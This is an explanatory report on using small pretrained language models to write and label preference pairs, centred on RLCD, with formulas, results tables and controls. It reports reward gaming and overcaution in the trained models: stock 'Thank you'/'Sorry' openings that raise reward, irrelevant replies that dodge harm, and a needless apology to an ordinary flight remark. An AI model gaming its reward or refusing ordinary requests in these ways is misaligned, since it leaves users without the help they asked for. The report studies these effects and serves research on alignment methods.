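# Whether Small Pretrained Language Models Can Generate Useful Preference Data

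## The question and the terms it rests on

Preference data consists of prompts with two responses each, one marked as better. Developers use it late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text, to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. At first, paid annotators marked the responses. Later work used other language models, usually large ones, to do the marking, and often used models to write the responses too. Whether a small model can do this work without human labels or a stronger model's help is a newer question, and the answer depends a good deal on which part of the work is meant.

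In one example of a preference pair, a user who has asked how to ruin someone's reputation now wants to make an insulting claim about a person. The chosen response advises against it because the claim is probably false and could have serious consequences for that person's life. The rejected response tells the user to go ahead, while admitting that nothing justifies the claim. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) generated both responses by prompting LLaMA-7B, a model Meta released in 2023, once for a good answer and once for a bad one, and nobody ranked the two by hand.

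### How a pair trains a model

One way to use such pairs is to train a preference model first. This is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a single score, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts two scores into the probability that a judge picks the chosen response $y_c$ over the rejected response $y_r$:

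$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If the cautious response scores 2.0 and the encouraging one 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is about 82%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 18% and the loss 1.70, so a pair that the preference model ranks wrongly changes it much more than a pair it ranks correctly. The developer then trains the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes new responses, the preference model (now called a reward model) scores them, and a penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from its starting point.

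Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal, a high reward with a penalty for drift, and used the fact that its best solution has a known form: the starting model's probabilities, each multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model makes a response than the starting model did, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The extra term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry formula:

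$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drift. The loss falls when training shifts probability toward the chosen response relative to the rejected one. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 and lowers that of the rejected response by 6, the bracket holds 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73% and a loss of 0.31. The weight of this pair in the next update drops from 0.50 to 0.27, because DPO gives more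 weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

Neither formula has a term for how good the chosen response is, so in theory two mediocre answers in the right order give a usable signal, as do two excellent ones. Both formulas also assume the order is correct, so a wrong label trains the model toward the worse response just as efficiently as a correct label trains it toward the better one.

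### Where the pairs came from

Much of the later work builds on two papers from the AI company Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) turned a plain text predictor into an assistant without further training. They put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, before the user's message, and the model continued in the same style. The assistant in those conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate, but none showed it refusing a dangerous request. The prompted models still often avoided harmful behaviour, which suggests that they drew on something from pretraining that the examples did not show. Small models typically did worse on language and coding tests with the prompt than without it, presumably because it confused them, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets)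 wrote better code with it.

The human-labelled pairs came a year later, from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with models, nearly all with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at every turn. They picked the more helpful and honest reply when working on helpfulness, but when working on harmlessness they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which then became the rejected one. The first batch held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The collection, often called HH-RLHF, is now commonly used in experiments. Yang and colleagues took more than 40,000 conversations from each half as starting prompts.

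Anthropic's researchers agreed with this dataset's crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so producing labels as good as theirs is a lower standard for a model than it sounds. "Better" also covers more than one quality. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other.

### Replacing the annotator, then the large model

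In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, a language model decides which of two responses is better. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the term to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Anthropic trained an assistant without human labels for harm, and describes RLAIF as now a default method. Statistically, RLAIF makes a small change, replacing the probability that a person prefers one response with the probability that a model does. The results then depend on how closely the model's probability matches the person's.

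In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave a labelling model a text with two numbered responses, asked which was better, and read off the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as its next word. They trained the reward model on these probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, without rounding them to a single winner. On summarization, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to one with only supervised training 71% of the time. With human labels, the figure was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The labelling model in that comparison was much larger than the model it helped to train. With a labelling model of the same size, the figure was 68%, which suggests that, at least on summarization, most of the benefit did not depend on a larger labelling model.

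The most obvious reason to replace human annotators with a model is cost. Lee and colleagues estimate that labelling by a model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation. Using a large model can still be expensive. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the preference labels for Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, cost about $10,000 in calls to OpenAI's GPT-4o. That amount might matter to a university group, though hardly to a large company.

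The same recipe shows why some researchers want independence from the large developers. Tülu 3 takes many of its responses from models of around 70 billion parameters and all of its quality ratings from GPT-4o. Anyone who repeats the recipe needs access to a proprietary model, and the result is partly distilled from that model's judgement.

The remaining motive is that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to ask, as Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap*. People may not be able to help either. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that human supervision grows less reliable as tasks get harder, since models can copy mistakes in demonstrations and exploit flaws in feedback. Small models have better teachers available, but experiments on small models are a cheap way to test whether a model can be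 trained without one. It is uncertain how well the results apply to larger models. Bai and colleagues found that preference training lowered their smaller models' scores on a wide range of tests but raised their larger models' scores, and they warned against naive extrapolation from small models.

### Base models, tuned models and what counts as small

A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests and good answers to them, written by people or, often, by stronger models. This difference affects how much a claim of "no human labels" means. Wen and colleagues note that the chat versions of Llama 2 were trained on nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgements. If such a model labels a new set of pairs, its labels still depend on a great deal of earlier human labelling, even though nobody labelled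 those pairs.

The studies differ in whether they use base or instruction-tuned models. Yang and colleagues wrote their pairs with base LLaMA models, and Song and colleagues ran their main experiments on base models to exclude the effects of later training. Lee and colleagues used instruction-tuned models for labelling, and Geng and colleagues took their responses from instruction-tuned models. Success with a base model is evidence about what the model learned in pretraining, but success with an instruction-tuned model may only show that earlier supervision can be passed on cheaply. That is useful in practice, but it is a different finding.

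"Small" has no fixed meaning. In 2023 it often meant 7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues generated preference pairs with models of that size and of 30 billion. By 2025 Geng and colleagues were generating text with models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion. Papers from 2026 on other uses of language models set different limits. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) covers "lightweight" models from 0.27 to about 4 billion, while *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, counts everything under roughly 20 billion as small. This report considers models from about 125 million to 8 billion parameters, with 30 billion as the larger comparison. Even within that range, parameter count is a rough guide. Song and colleagues measure size by pretraining compute, and they class Llama-2 7B as small alongside Qwen models of half a billion parameters.

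### Three abilities that can come apart

To generate useful preference data, a model may have to write a better and a worse response to the same prompt, and it may have to recognise which of two responses is better. The finished pairs also have to improve whatever model trains on them. Writing the two responses and recognising the better one are separate skills in language models. A model that can do the first cannot always do the second, although a person normally can.

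Song and colleagues found that some models could produce correct answers but not reliably identify them. They sampled 128 answers to each mathematics problem from a base model, had the same model grade them, and compared the accuracy of the best-graded answers with the accuracy of all of them. Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B got a fair share of answers right, but with nearly every grading method, keeping only their highest-rated answers left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Mathematics is a hard test of judgement because checking a solution takes some of the same reasoning as finding it, so a model that fails there might still be able to tell a rude reply from a civil one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) classifies gaps between generating and judging answers by what the model has to verify, and treats factual recall and aesthetic quality as different cases.

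The reverse also occurs. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model, on part of the HH-RLHF data and used it to label the rest. Models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters trained on its labels did about as well as models trained on the crowdworkers' labels, and sometimes better. OPT-125M wrote none of the responses it judged. The experiment shows that a very small model can learn to judge responses from human labels, but not that it can do so without them. Among far stronger models, *UQ* (2025) reports that the ability to check answers to hard questions grows faster than the ability to produce them.

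Preference pairs may be useful even if the responses don't come from a strong model and aren't judged. Geng and colleagues paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter model with responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and always marked the larger model's response as chosen, without comparing the two. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on those pairs matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks, even though the model that wrote the chosen responses was no stronger than the model being trained.

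A correct label doesn't make a pair useful either. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), which works with models of 70 to 410 million parameters, creates rejected responses by damaging good text: cutting it off mid-clause, shuffling its sentences, or attaching a continuation from a different document. The order of each pair is almost certainly correct, and no model has to write or judge anything. But a preference model could learn to rank such pairs perfectly just by detecting the damage, which would be little help in choosing between the two fluent replies about ruining someone's reputation.

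## Writing both halves of a pair with opposite prompts

Damaging good text produces pairs in which one half is known to be better, but the difference between the halves is crude. Opposite prompts also produce pairs with a known better half, and both replies are fluent. The pair about ruining someone's reputation was made this way. Yang and colleagues call their version of the method reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), and it is still the main test of the idea on a small base model.

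### From one dialogue to a trained model

Yang and colleagues used a mild example in their slides presenting RLCD. A user writes "Joe is so annoying", and the text then ends with "Assistant:", the model's cue to continue. RLCD makes two copies of this text and adds "(harmless)" before the colon in one and "(harmful)" in the other. The first copy leads to the reply "I'm sorry to hear that. Could Joe just be having a bad day?" The second leads to a swear word and a remark about hating people like that. These replies are so tidy that someone probably wrote them for the slide, whereas the pair about ruining a person's reputation is a real sample.

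The method works with a base model because a transcript that announces a harmful reply is more likely to continue with one.

In the experiments, LLaMA-7B sampled its replies at temperature 1, so it drew each word according to its unaltered probabilities. A reply ended where the model began to write the human's next turn. If the model never began that turn, the software sampled again, up to five times, and in very rare cases skipped the dialogue. The software then labeled the reply to the positive prompt 1 and the other reply 0.

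RLCD used the finished pairs to train a preference model, which also started as base LLaMA-7B. The preference model's scores served as the reward in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Through PPO, the language model learned to give, in an ordinary dialogue, the kind of reply it had earlier given only when the description called for it. RLCD also used its own preference model to choose the reinforcement learning settings, such as the strength of the penalty for drift, by scoring 1,000 sample outputs for each combination. None of these steps used a stronger model, and GPT-4 was used only to judge the finished models.

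Real pairs are often messy. In one randomly selected dialogue, a user asks how to vandalise someone's mailbox. LLaMA-7B's chosen reply gave joking instructions, and its rejected reply began to explain the settings of an email program. LLaMA-30B did no better on the same dialogue. Its chosen reply said there were lots of ways to help, while its rejected reply scolded the user for not knowing right from wrong. The rejected reply also contained the words "unethical, immoral, illegal", so the model had probably taken these words from the negative description and applied them to the user.

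### How the two prompts should differ

Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the wanted quality, and the two should otherwise look as similar as possible, because a preference model can learn any difference that regularly separates chosen replies from rejected ones. If the positive prompt were a formal paragraph and the negative prompt a curt line, the chosen replies would probably be more formal too, and the preference model might reward formality. Changing only a few words in parentheses between the two prompts avoids most of this. They also advise spending more effort on the similarity than on the strength of the contrast, because RLCD amplified even small hints.

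Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when their descriptions mentioned politeness. The model soon learned to start most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which raised its reward. This made the replies less harmful in a trivial sense, but it wasn't the behaviour anyone wanted, so they removed many of the mentions of politeness. *RLCSD* (2026), a method for training models on tasks with checkable answers, follows similar reasoning. It places correct and incorrect solutions in an identical template and uses the difference between their effects on each word's probability, so that most of the effect of their shared style cancels out.

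The plain descriptions "(harmless response)" and "(harmful response)" come from a side experiment. For the main harmlessness run, Yang and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of descriptions to match the 16 instructions that *Constitutional AI* used for scoring, and one pair was picked at random for each dialogue. One pair contrasts a "helpful, honest, inoffensive response" with an "unhelpful, dishonest, toxic response", and another contrasts "a very kind person" with "a really evil person". Several pairs cover helpfulness as well as harmlessness. The helpfulness task used a single pair, "giving a helpful response" and "giving an unhelpful response".

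The side experiment shows why the mixture mattered. Its four pairs of descriptions covered only harm, toxicity, ethics and offence. The resulting model often gave replies unrelated to the conversation, although GPT-4 judged it less harmful than a model trained with AI feedback in 80.3% of comparisons. Irrelevant replies are an easy way to avoid harm, and the descriptions did not discourage them.

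In longer dialogues, RLCD also attaches the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns, so a positive prompt labels the earlier replies as toxic and only the next one as inoffensive. In the conversation about ruining someone's reputation, the assistant has already recommended forged documents. Without the reversed label, a text predictor would be likely to continue with similar advice. Labelling the earlier advice as toxic makes a refusal a more plausible continuation. The negative prompt labels the forgery advice as acceptable and asks for something worse. The dialogue about Joe has no earlier assistant turn, so its prompts don't change.

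The similarity rule was looser for the third task, writing story outlines. One positive prompt started the reply by promising "interesting twists and turns", and its negative counterpart introduced "a very generic outline". Another negative prompt said the premise was difficult and offered an outline on a slightly different topic. All the prompts ended with "1." so that the model would continue with a numbered list.

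### Why a request can label better than a judge

In RLAIF, both replies come from the same prompt, so they are often about equally good or bad, and the label depends heavily on the labelling model's errors. Yang and colleagues analyse the difference with a simple model. Suppose each reply has a true quality, and that quality varies from sample to sample around an average set by the prompt, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the positive prompt has average $\mu_+$ and the negative prompt $\mu_-$, their assumptions imply that RLCD's label is correct with probability

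$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If the prompts have no effect, the probability is 50%. A shift of one standard deviation gives 76%, and a shift of three gives 98%.

In RLAIF the two averages are equal, so the label's accuracy depends on how accurately the model scores each reply. If the scoring errors are as large as the natural variation in quality, the labels are correct 75% of the time. To match that, opposite prompts have to separate the two averages by about one standard deviation. If the scoring errors were half as large, the labels would be correct about 85% of the time, and the prompts would have to separate the averages further. There is therefore reason to expect RLCD's advantage to shrink as models get better at judging.

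In the model, RLCD gains accuracy partly by producing easier pairs, since a large shift leaves few close calls, but it is also more accurate on close pairs. When Yang and colleagues simulated pairs whose true qualities differed by at most 0.2 standard deviations, RLAIF labelled 52.8% of them correctly, and RLCD with a shift of three standard deviations labelled 57.4% correctly, because even among close pairs the positive prompt's reply is more often the better one. The equal errors are an assumption made for convenience, and in practice fewer than 75% of either method's labels matched those of a reward model trained on human preferences.

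### Results with 7B and 30B data

The outline task used 40,000 story premises from the internet, and each of the two dialogue tasks used about as many prompts from HH-RLHF. All three tasks trained LLaMA-7B on data written by either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B.

For each matchup, human annotators compared 200 pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 to 8. Yang and colleagues converted the ratings so that the two methods' scores add up to 9, which makes 4.5 a tie. GPT-4 picked a winner in 1,000 comparisons. The table shows RLCD's result first and RLAIF's second.

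| Task and quality judged | 7B data, GPT-4 (%) | 7B data, humans | 30B data, GPT-4 (%) | 30B data, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness prompts, harmlessness | 84.8 / 15.2 | 5.62 / 3.38 | 60.3 / 39.7 | 4.71 / 4.29 |
| Harmlessness prompts, helpfulness | 71.0 / 29.0 | 4.64 / 4.36 | 55.3 / 44.7 | 4.50 / 4.50 |
| Helpfulness prompts, helpfulness | 85.4 / 14.6 | 5.88 / 3.12 | 47.8 / 52.2 | 4.51 / 4.49 |
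| Story outlines, quality | 78.5 / 21.5 | 5.97 / 3.03 | 35.9 / 64.1 | 4.76 / 4.24 |

With 7B data, both GPT-4 and the annotators clearly favoured RLCD on the main quality of each task. With 30B data, the annotators saw at most a small difference. GPT-4's 47.8% on helpfulness could be chance in 1,000 comparisons, but its preference for RLAIF's outlines is far too strong for that. The annotators slightly preferred RLCD's outlines. On the 200 outline pairs that both judged, GPT-4 and the annotators agreed only 59% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the outlines from 7B data, so it is hard to say which method produced better outlines with 30B data.

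RLCD's lead disappeared partly because RLAIF improved with the larger model and partly because RLCD gained little from it. Against untrained LLaMA-7B, RLCD won 90.7% of GPT-4's helpfulness comparisons with 7B data and 81.3% with 30B data. For outlines, its share fell from 76.0% to 55.7%, and its human score fell from 6.02 to 5.03. Scores from a separate reward model trained on human preferences followed a similar pattern for helpfulness. RLAIF's score rose from 0.06 to 0.91 when the larger model wrote and labelled its data, while RLCD's fell from 0.98 to 0.80.

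Yang and colleagues used the same prompts for both sizes, but suggest that a larger model may need prompts that differ less. Such a model probably follows each prompt more closely, which would make the two responses so easy to tell apart that a preference model learns little from them. They did not test this, but if it is right, the 30B results underestimate what opposite prompts could do with a larger model.

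When asked what Thomas Edison invented, untrained LLaMA-7B answered "An alkaline battery", and the RLAIF model trained on 7B data said only that he was an American inventor and businessman. The RLCD model wrote a full paragraph about the phonograph, the light bulb and the power grid. Its answer was much more informative, but it also wrongly credited Edison with the video camera, and longer answers can sway a judge. On harmlessness, the RLCD model's replies were less varied. In a sample of them, 66% of three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 97% for the RLAIF model, because the RLCD model's refusals, though often correct, repeated the same wording.

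### What the controls rule out

RLCD's success might come from the positive prompt alone. To check this, Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B by ordinary supervised learning on only the chosen replies, a method known as context distillation. GPT-4 preferred RLCD to this model in 69.7% of comparisons on harmlessness, 89.5% on helpfulness and 71.8% on outlines. The human annotators also preferred RLCD on helpfulness (5.73 to 3.27) and outlines (5.67 to 3.33), but they scored the two almost equally on harmlessness (4.51 and 4.49). They therefore found no benefit from adding the bad replies and reinforcement learning on harmlessness, the quality that the method's standard example illustrates. The comparison changes both the training algorithm and the data, so it can't show by itself that the contrast caused the gains on the other tasks.

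A second control keeps reinforcement learning and gives RLAIF the positive prompt, to test whether that prompt accounts for most of RLCD's advantage. LLaMA-7B wrote both replies under the positive prompt and then judged which was better. GPT-4 still preferred RLCD by 81.2 to 18.8 on harmlessness, 89.9 to 10.1 on helpfulness and 81.0 to 19.0 on outlines, about the same as against ordinary RLAIF. Yang and colleagues conclude that the contrast between the prompts matters much more than the wording of the positive one.

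That conclusion is reasonable, but "contrast" covers two things here, because RLCD's replies differ more from each other and their labels come from the prompts, not from LLaMA-7B. When Yang and colleagues kept the contrasting replies but had LLaMA-7B relabel them, most of the benefit disappeared, so wide differences between replies are not enough if a poor judge ranks them.

Weak labels were another possible explanation. LLaMA-7B tended to give probabilities close to 50%, which give a preference model little to learn from, while RLCD's labels were always 1 or 0. Rounding RLAIF's labels to 1 or 0 hardly helped, and GPT-4 still preferred RLCD by 85.3 to 14.7 on harmlessness and 87.5 to 12.5 on helpfulness. Adding a few worked examples to the judge's prompt did not make RLAIF competitive at 7B either. At 30B, the examples made RLAIF's model less harmful than RLCD's, by 57.9 to 42.1, but the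 model had learned to give a stock apology. For example, when a user mentioned a flight from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it replied that it was sorry and wasn't sure how to help.

RLAIF was also a weak baseline at 7B. Yang and colleagues had to rebuild the method because Anthropic had not released its code, and Anthropic's own results already suggested that a model needs well over 10 billion parameters to label harmlessness better than chance. The large margins at 7B show that opposite prompts work where self-labelling fails, but they are weaker evidence of how good the resulting assistant is. RLCD also offers less to a developer who already has some human labels. When such labels made up 20% of the data for both methods, its lead on helpfulness fell to 55.8 against 44.2.

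### Other methods that write pairs by prompting

In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, which appeared shortly before RLCD, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) also built pairs from base LLaMA models by varying the prompt. They used good prompts of different strength and no bad ones. They ranked answers from LLaMA-30B with a few carefully written example conversations first, answers from LLaMA-7B with a single example last, and answers from three other combinations in between. Kim and colleagues say this rule of thumb was often wrong. They discarded doubtful pairs with simple filters and a reward model trained on 20,000 pairs of answers from StackExchange, a question site where users vote on answers, so the filtering relied partly on human judgement. About 13,000 pairs remained.

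Their final LLaMA-7B model beat Alpaca, which was trained on an OpenAI model's outputs, in 55% of human comparisons. The result doesn't show that a 7B model can supply both halves of a pair, because the chosen replies often came from a model more than four times as large as the one in training. The method also loses the close similarity between the two replies that RLCD aims for, because model size and the number and quality of examples all change together.

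In *Learning Preference Model for LLMs via Automatic Preference Data Generation* (2023), Huang, Zhao and colleagues come closer to RLCD's procedure but use a much stronger model. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write both answers in a single response, one "useful" and one "useless", or one "correct" and one that "contains wrong information". They used 12 such pairs of phrases to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An expert who reviewed a sample found the chosen answer better in 83% of cases, about equal in 16% and worse in 1%. Some of the ties came from requests where the bad quality does no harm, such as fabrication in a short story.

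Huang and colleagues worried that a preference model trained on such pairs might learn only to sort good answers from bad, and not to judge finer degrees of quality. So they also had GPT-3.5 make good answers worse step by step, and paired its answers with those of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B were used only as the preference models trained on the 42,000 pairs. On a test of about 200 human-labelled pairs, the 7B version reached 83% accuracy, compared with 81% for a LLaMA-7B trained on Anthropic's human labels. Training only on the pairs made with opposite phrases gave 76%. No human labelled the training pairs, but their quality depended on a proprietary model, so the experiment gives no evidence that a small model could have written them.

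*Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2025) took the chosen answers from an existing dataset and had a GPT model write only the unhelpful ones. For a question about when Virgin Australia started operating, the chosen answer gives the date, and the rejected one says that the airline "definitely exists and has airplanes that fly to different places". A preference model can learn from this pair to value a specific answer, but few real assistants fail so obviously.

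*PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared RLCD's short descriptions with a longer procedure in which the model first writes how one would answer well, or badly, and then writes the answer. GPT-4 agreed with the labels of 75.5% of the pairs from short descriptions and 91.5% of those from the longer procedure. Wang and colleagues think fixed descriptions push every answer toward the same contrast, while the written reasoning adapts to the question. Yi-34B-Chat, an instruction-tuned model, generated both sets of pairs, and a 7B base model may be unable to plan a deliberately bad answer.

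Their experiment also repeats the comparison between RLCD and RLAIF, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning and a model of about the size at which the original results became mixed. The results were again mixed on two benchmarks that use a GPT model as judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, RLCD's pairs raised Yi-6B-Chat's score from 11.8 to 16.9, while RLAIF's pairs left it almost unchanged at 11.7. On MT-Bench, RLAIF's pairs raised the score from 6.0 to 6.5, while RLCD's raised it only to 6.1.

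For small base models, the nearest later test is by Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote principles and their opposites, and base Mistral-7B answered each question under several sets of them. The method skips preference labels altogether. It trains the model to make each answer $y_j$ more likely under the principles $c_j$ that produced it, compared both with the other answers and with the other principles. For a question $x$ and $C$ sets of principles, training raises

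$$\frac{1}{2C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k}\pi(y_k \mid x,c_j)}+\log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k}\pi(y_j \mid x,c_k)}\right)$$

Suppose there are two sets of principles, one kind and one cruel, and a kind answer is four times as likely under the kind set. The second fraction is then 4 divided by the average of 4 and 1, or 1.6, and its logarithm is 0.47. The logarithm can't exceed 0.69, which it approaches as the answer becomes almost impossible under the cruel set.

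After three rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model to base Mistral-7B in 66% of comparisons on helpfulness questions and 77% on harmlessness questions, corrected for answer length. Against the official instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the figures were 54% and 57%. With 250 questions in each group, 54% is hard to distinguish from a tie. When asked how to pick a lock, the base model listed the tools, and the trained model recommended a locksmith.

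This supports RLCD's premise that a 7B base model already connects descriptions of good and bad behaviour with the behaviour itself, strongly enough to learn from its own answers. But Fränken and colleagues tested their model with the principles in its prompt, whereas RLCD's model had to behave well without any description. Their training also rewards the model for following the opposite principles when those are in the prompt, so it makes the model more responsive to instructions without making it prefer good principles.

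No one appears to have repeated RLCD itself with a small base model from 2025 or 2026. The LLaMA figures are from 2023 and come from one family of models and largely one research group. Base models of the same size have improved since then. If their ability to judge responses has improved faster than the contrast between the responses they write to opposite prompts, RLAIF may now catch up with RLCD well below 30 billion parameters.

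## Whether a small model can tell which response is better

When two responses come from opposite prompts, the prompts supply the label, so nobody has to compare the responses. This works only if the developer writes the prompts before the responses exist, and some pairs still get the wrong label. Correcting those pairs, or labeling existing responses, requires comparing the two texts. A developer can use a small model for this by asking it which response is better, comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two texts, or first training it on human labels. Asking works badly with models below about 10 billion parameters, and on harmlessness it has done worse than guessing.

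### Asking for A or B

Yang and colleagues took their prompt format from *Constitutional AI*. The prompt contains the conversation, an instruction, and the two responses as options (A) and (B), and ends with "The answer is:". As in Lee and colleagues' experiments, the label consists of the model's probabilities for the two options. One of Anthropic's 16 instructions for harmlessness is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Anthropic also put a few solved examples before each question.

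Anthropic first tested whether models could identify the better response in 438 pairs that its researchers had written and ranked. The 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues supplied 221 of the pairs, and models could already get well over 90% of those right. The 217 new pairs were harder. They dealt mainly with subtle harms, and some compared an evasive reply with one that was both harmless and helpful. Pretrained models answered with A or B, and more capable models were more accurate. The trend suggested that pretrained models would need more than 52 billion parameters to compete with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Reasoning step by step before answering improved accuracy considerably, but mainly in the larger models.

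A related test used 254 conversations in which the assistant was either plainly harmful or plainly ethical, with a crowdworker and an independent reviewer both giving each one the lowest or the highest score on a five-point scale. Yang and colleagues base the threshold of well over 10 billion parameters on this test, and add that a model also needed solved examples to beat chance. The humans in these conversations were usually trying to provoke the assistant and wrote harmful things themselves, which Anthropic suspects made the task harder for small models.

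Yang and colleagues then gave LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B the 16 instructions, without solved examples, and used a single instruction for helpfulness. They trained a preference model on each set of answers and tested it on 2,000 pairs with human labels. In an extra run on harmlessness, they added Anthropic's solved examples. The table shows how often each preference model agreed with the human labels.

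| Source of the training labels | Harmlessness, 7B (%) | Helpfulness, 7B (%) | Harmlessness, 30B (%) | Helpfulness, 30B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 35.6 | 60.6 | 45.7 | 66.2 |
| Asking, with solved examples | 40.6 | – | 57.0 | – |
| Opposite prompts | 52.4 | 64.4 | 55.9 | 66.7 |

Asking the model which response was better worked reasonably well for helpfulness. The preference model trained on LLaMA-7B's answers scored about four points below the one trained on data from opposite prompts, and at 30B the two were level. On harmlessness, the preference model trained on LLaMA-7B's answers agreed with people only 35.6% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Using solved examples or a larger model alone didn't raise agreement above chance, but using both did, which fits Anthropic's results.

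A preference model that is wrong 64.4% of the time has learned something about harmlessness, but it tends to prefer the more harmful response. Reversing its verdicts would give 64.4% agreement, higher than any other harmlessness figure in the table. A developer would need some human labels to discover this, but not many, because random guessing gets 36 or fewer of 100 pairs right less than 1% of the time.

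Opposite prompts avoid the reversal, but the resulting labels agree with people 52.4% of the time, barely above chance. The assistant trained on these labels still won most of its comparisons, so agreement with people is evidently not all that matters.

### Why a small model picks the harmful reply

One explanation Yang and colleagues offer is that a small model reacts to the word "harmful" in the question. It may respond to individual words in the prompt but not to how they combine, so that asking for the "less harmful" response makes the harmful one more likely. Six of the 16 instructions ask for the "less harmful" response in those words. The same tendency is useful when a model writes pairs, because the description "(harmful response)" only has to make harmful text more likely, and the model doesn't have to interpret "less".

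The instructions may also ask for conflicting qualities. Several ask for helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and the helpful reply to a dangerous request is often the harmful one, a conflict Bai and colleagues had already encountered. But in their side experiment on harm alone, Yang and colleagues replaced the 16 instructions with four that don't mention helpfulness, and asking the model which response was better still produced a poor assistant. This is some evidence that the conflict isn't the main cause. Three of the four new instructions, though, ask for the response that is "less harmful", "less toxic" or "less offensive", so they would still mislead a model that reacts to single words.

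A more direct test would be to ask which response is *more* harmful and then use the opposite of the answer as the label. A model that reacts only to the word "harmful" would choose the harmful response under either question, so its labels should become much better.

LLaMA-7B's preferences were also weak. In the dialogue about ruining someone's reputation, RLAIF produced one reply that suggested posting the insult in a tweet and another that recommended a more general insult. Both help the user do something unkind, and neither is clearly better. LLaMA-7B assigned the second reply a 0.577 probability of being better, and about 60% of its labels were closer still to 0.5.

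### Relabelling the pairs from opposite prompts

The poor labels might be partly due to the pairs, since replies this similar are hard for anyone to rank. The relabelling experiment addresses this by using replies to opposite prompts, which differ more. Yang and colleagues trained a second assistant on those pairs, using the model's own A-or-B labels, and had GPT-4 compare it with the original assistant.

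With LLaMA-7B, the relabelled pairs won only 14.0% of comparisons against the labels from the prompts on harmlessness, 13.7% on helpfulness and 11.2% on story outlines. They did no better than ordinary RLAIF, which won 15.2%, 14.6% and 21.5% against the same opponent. This suggests that clearer differences between the replies didn't make judging easier. LLaMA-7B could, on average, write a good reply and a bad one, but it couldn't reliably tell them apart afterwards.

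At 30B, the two sources of labels gave similar results on harmlessness, where the prompts' labels won by 54.6 to 45.4, and on helpfulness, where the model's own choices won by 52.7 to 47.3. The model's choices won more clearly on outlines, by 63.6 to 36.4. The outline result is the least certain, because GPT-4 was the only judge here and outlines from 30B data are the case where it had often disagreed with human annotators.

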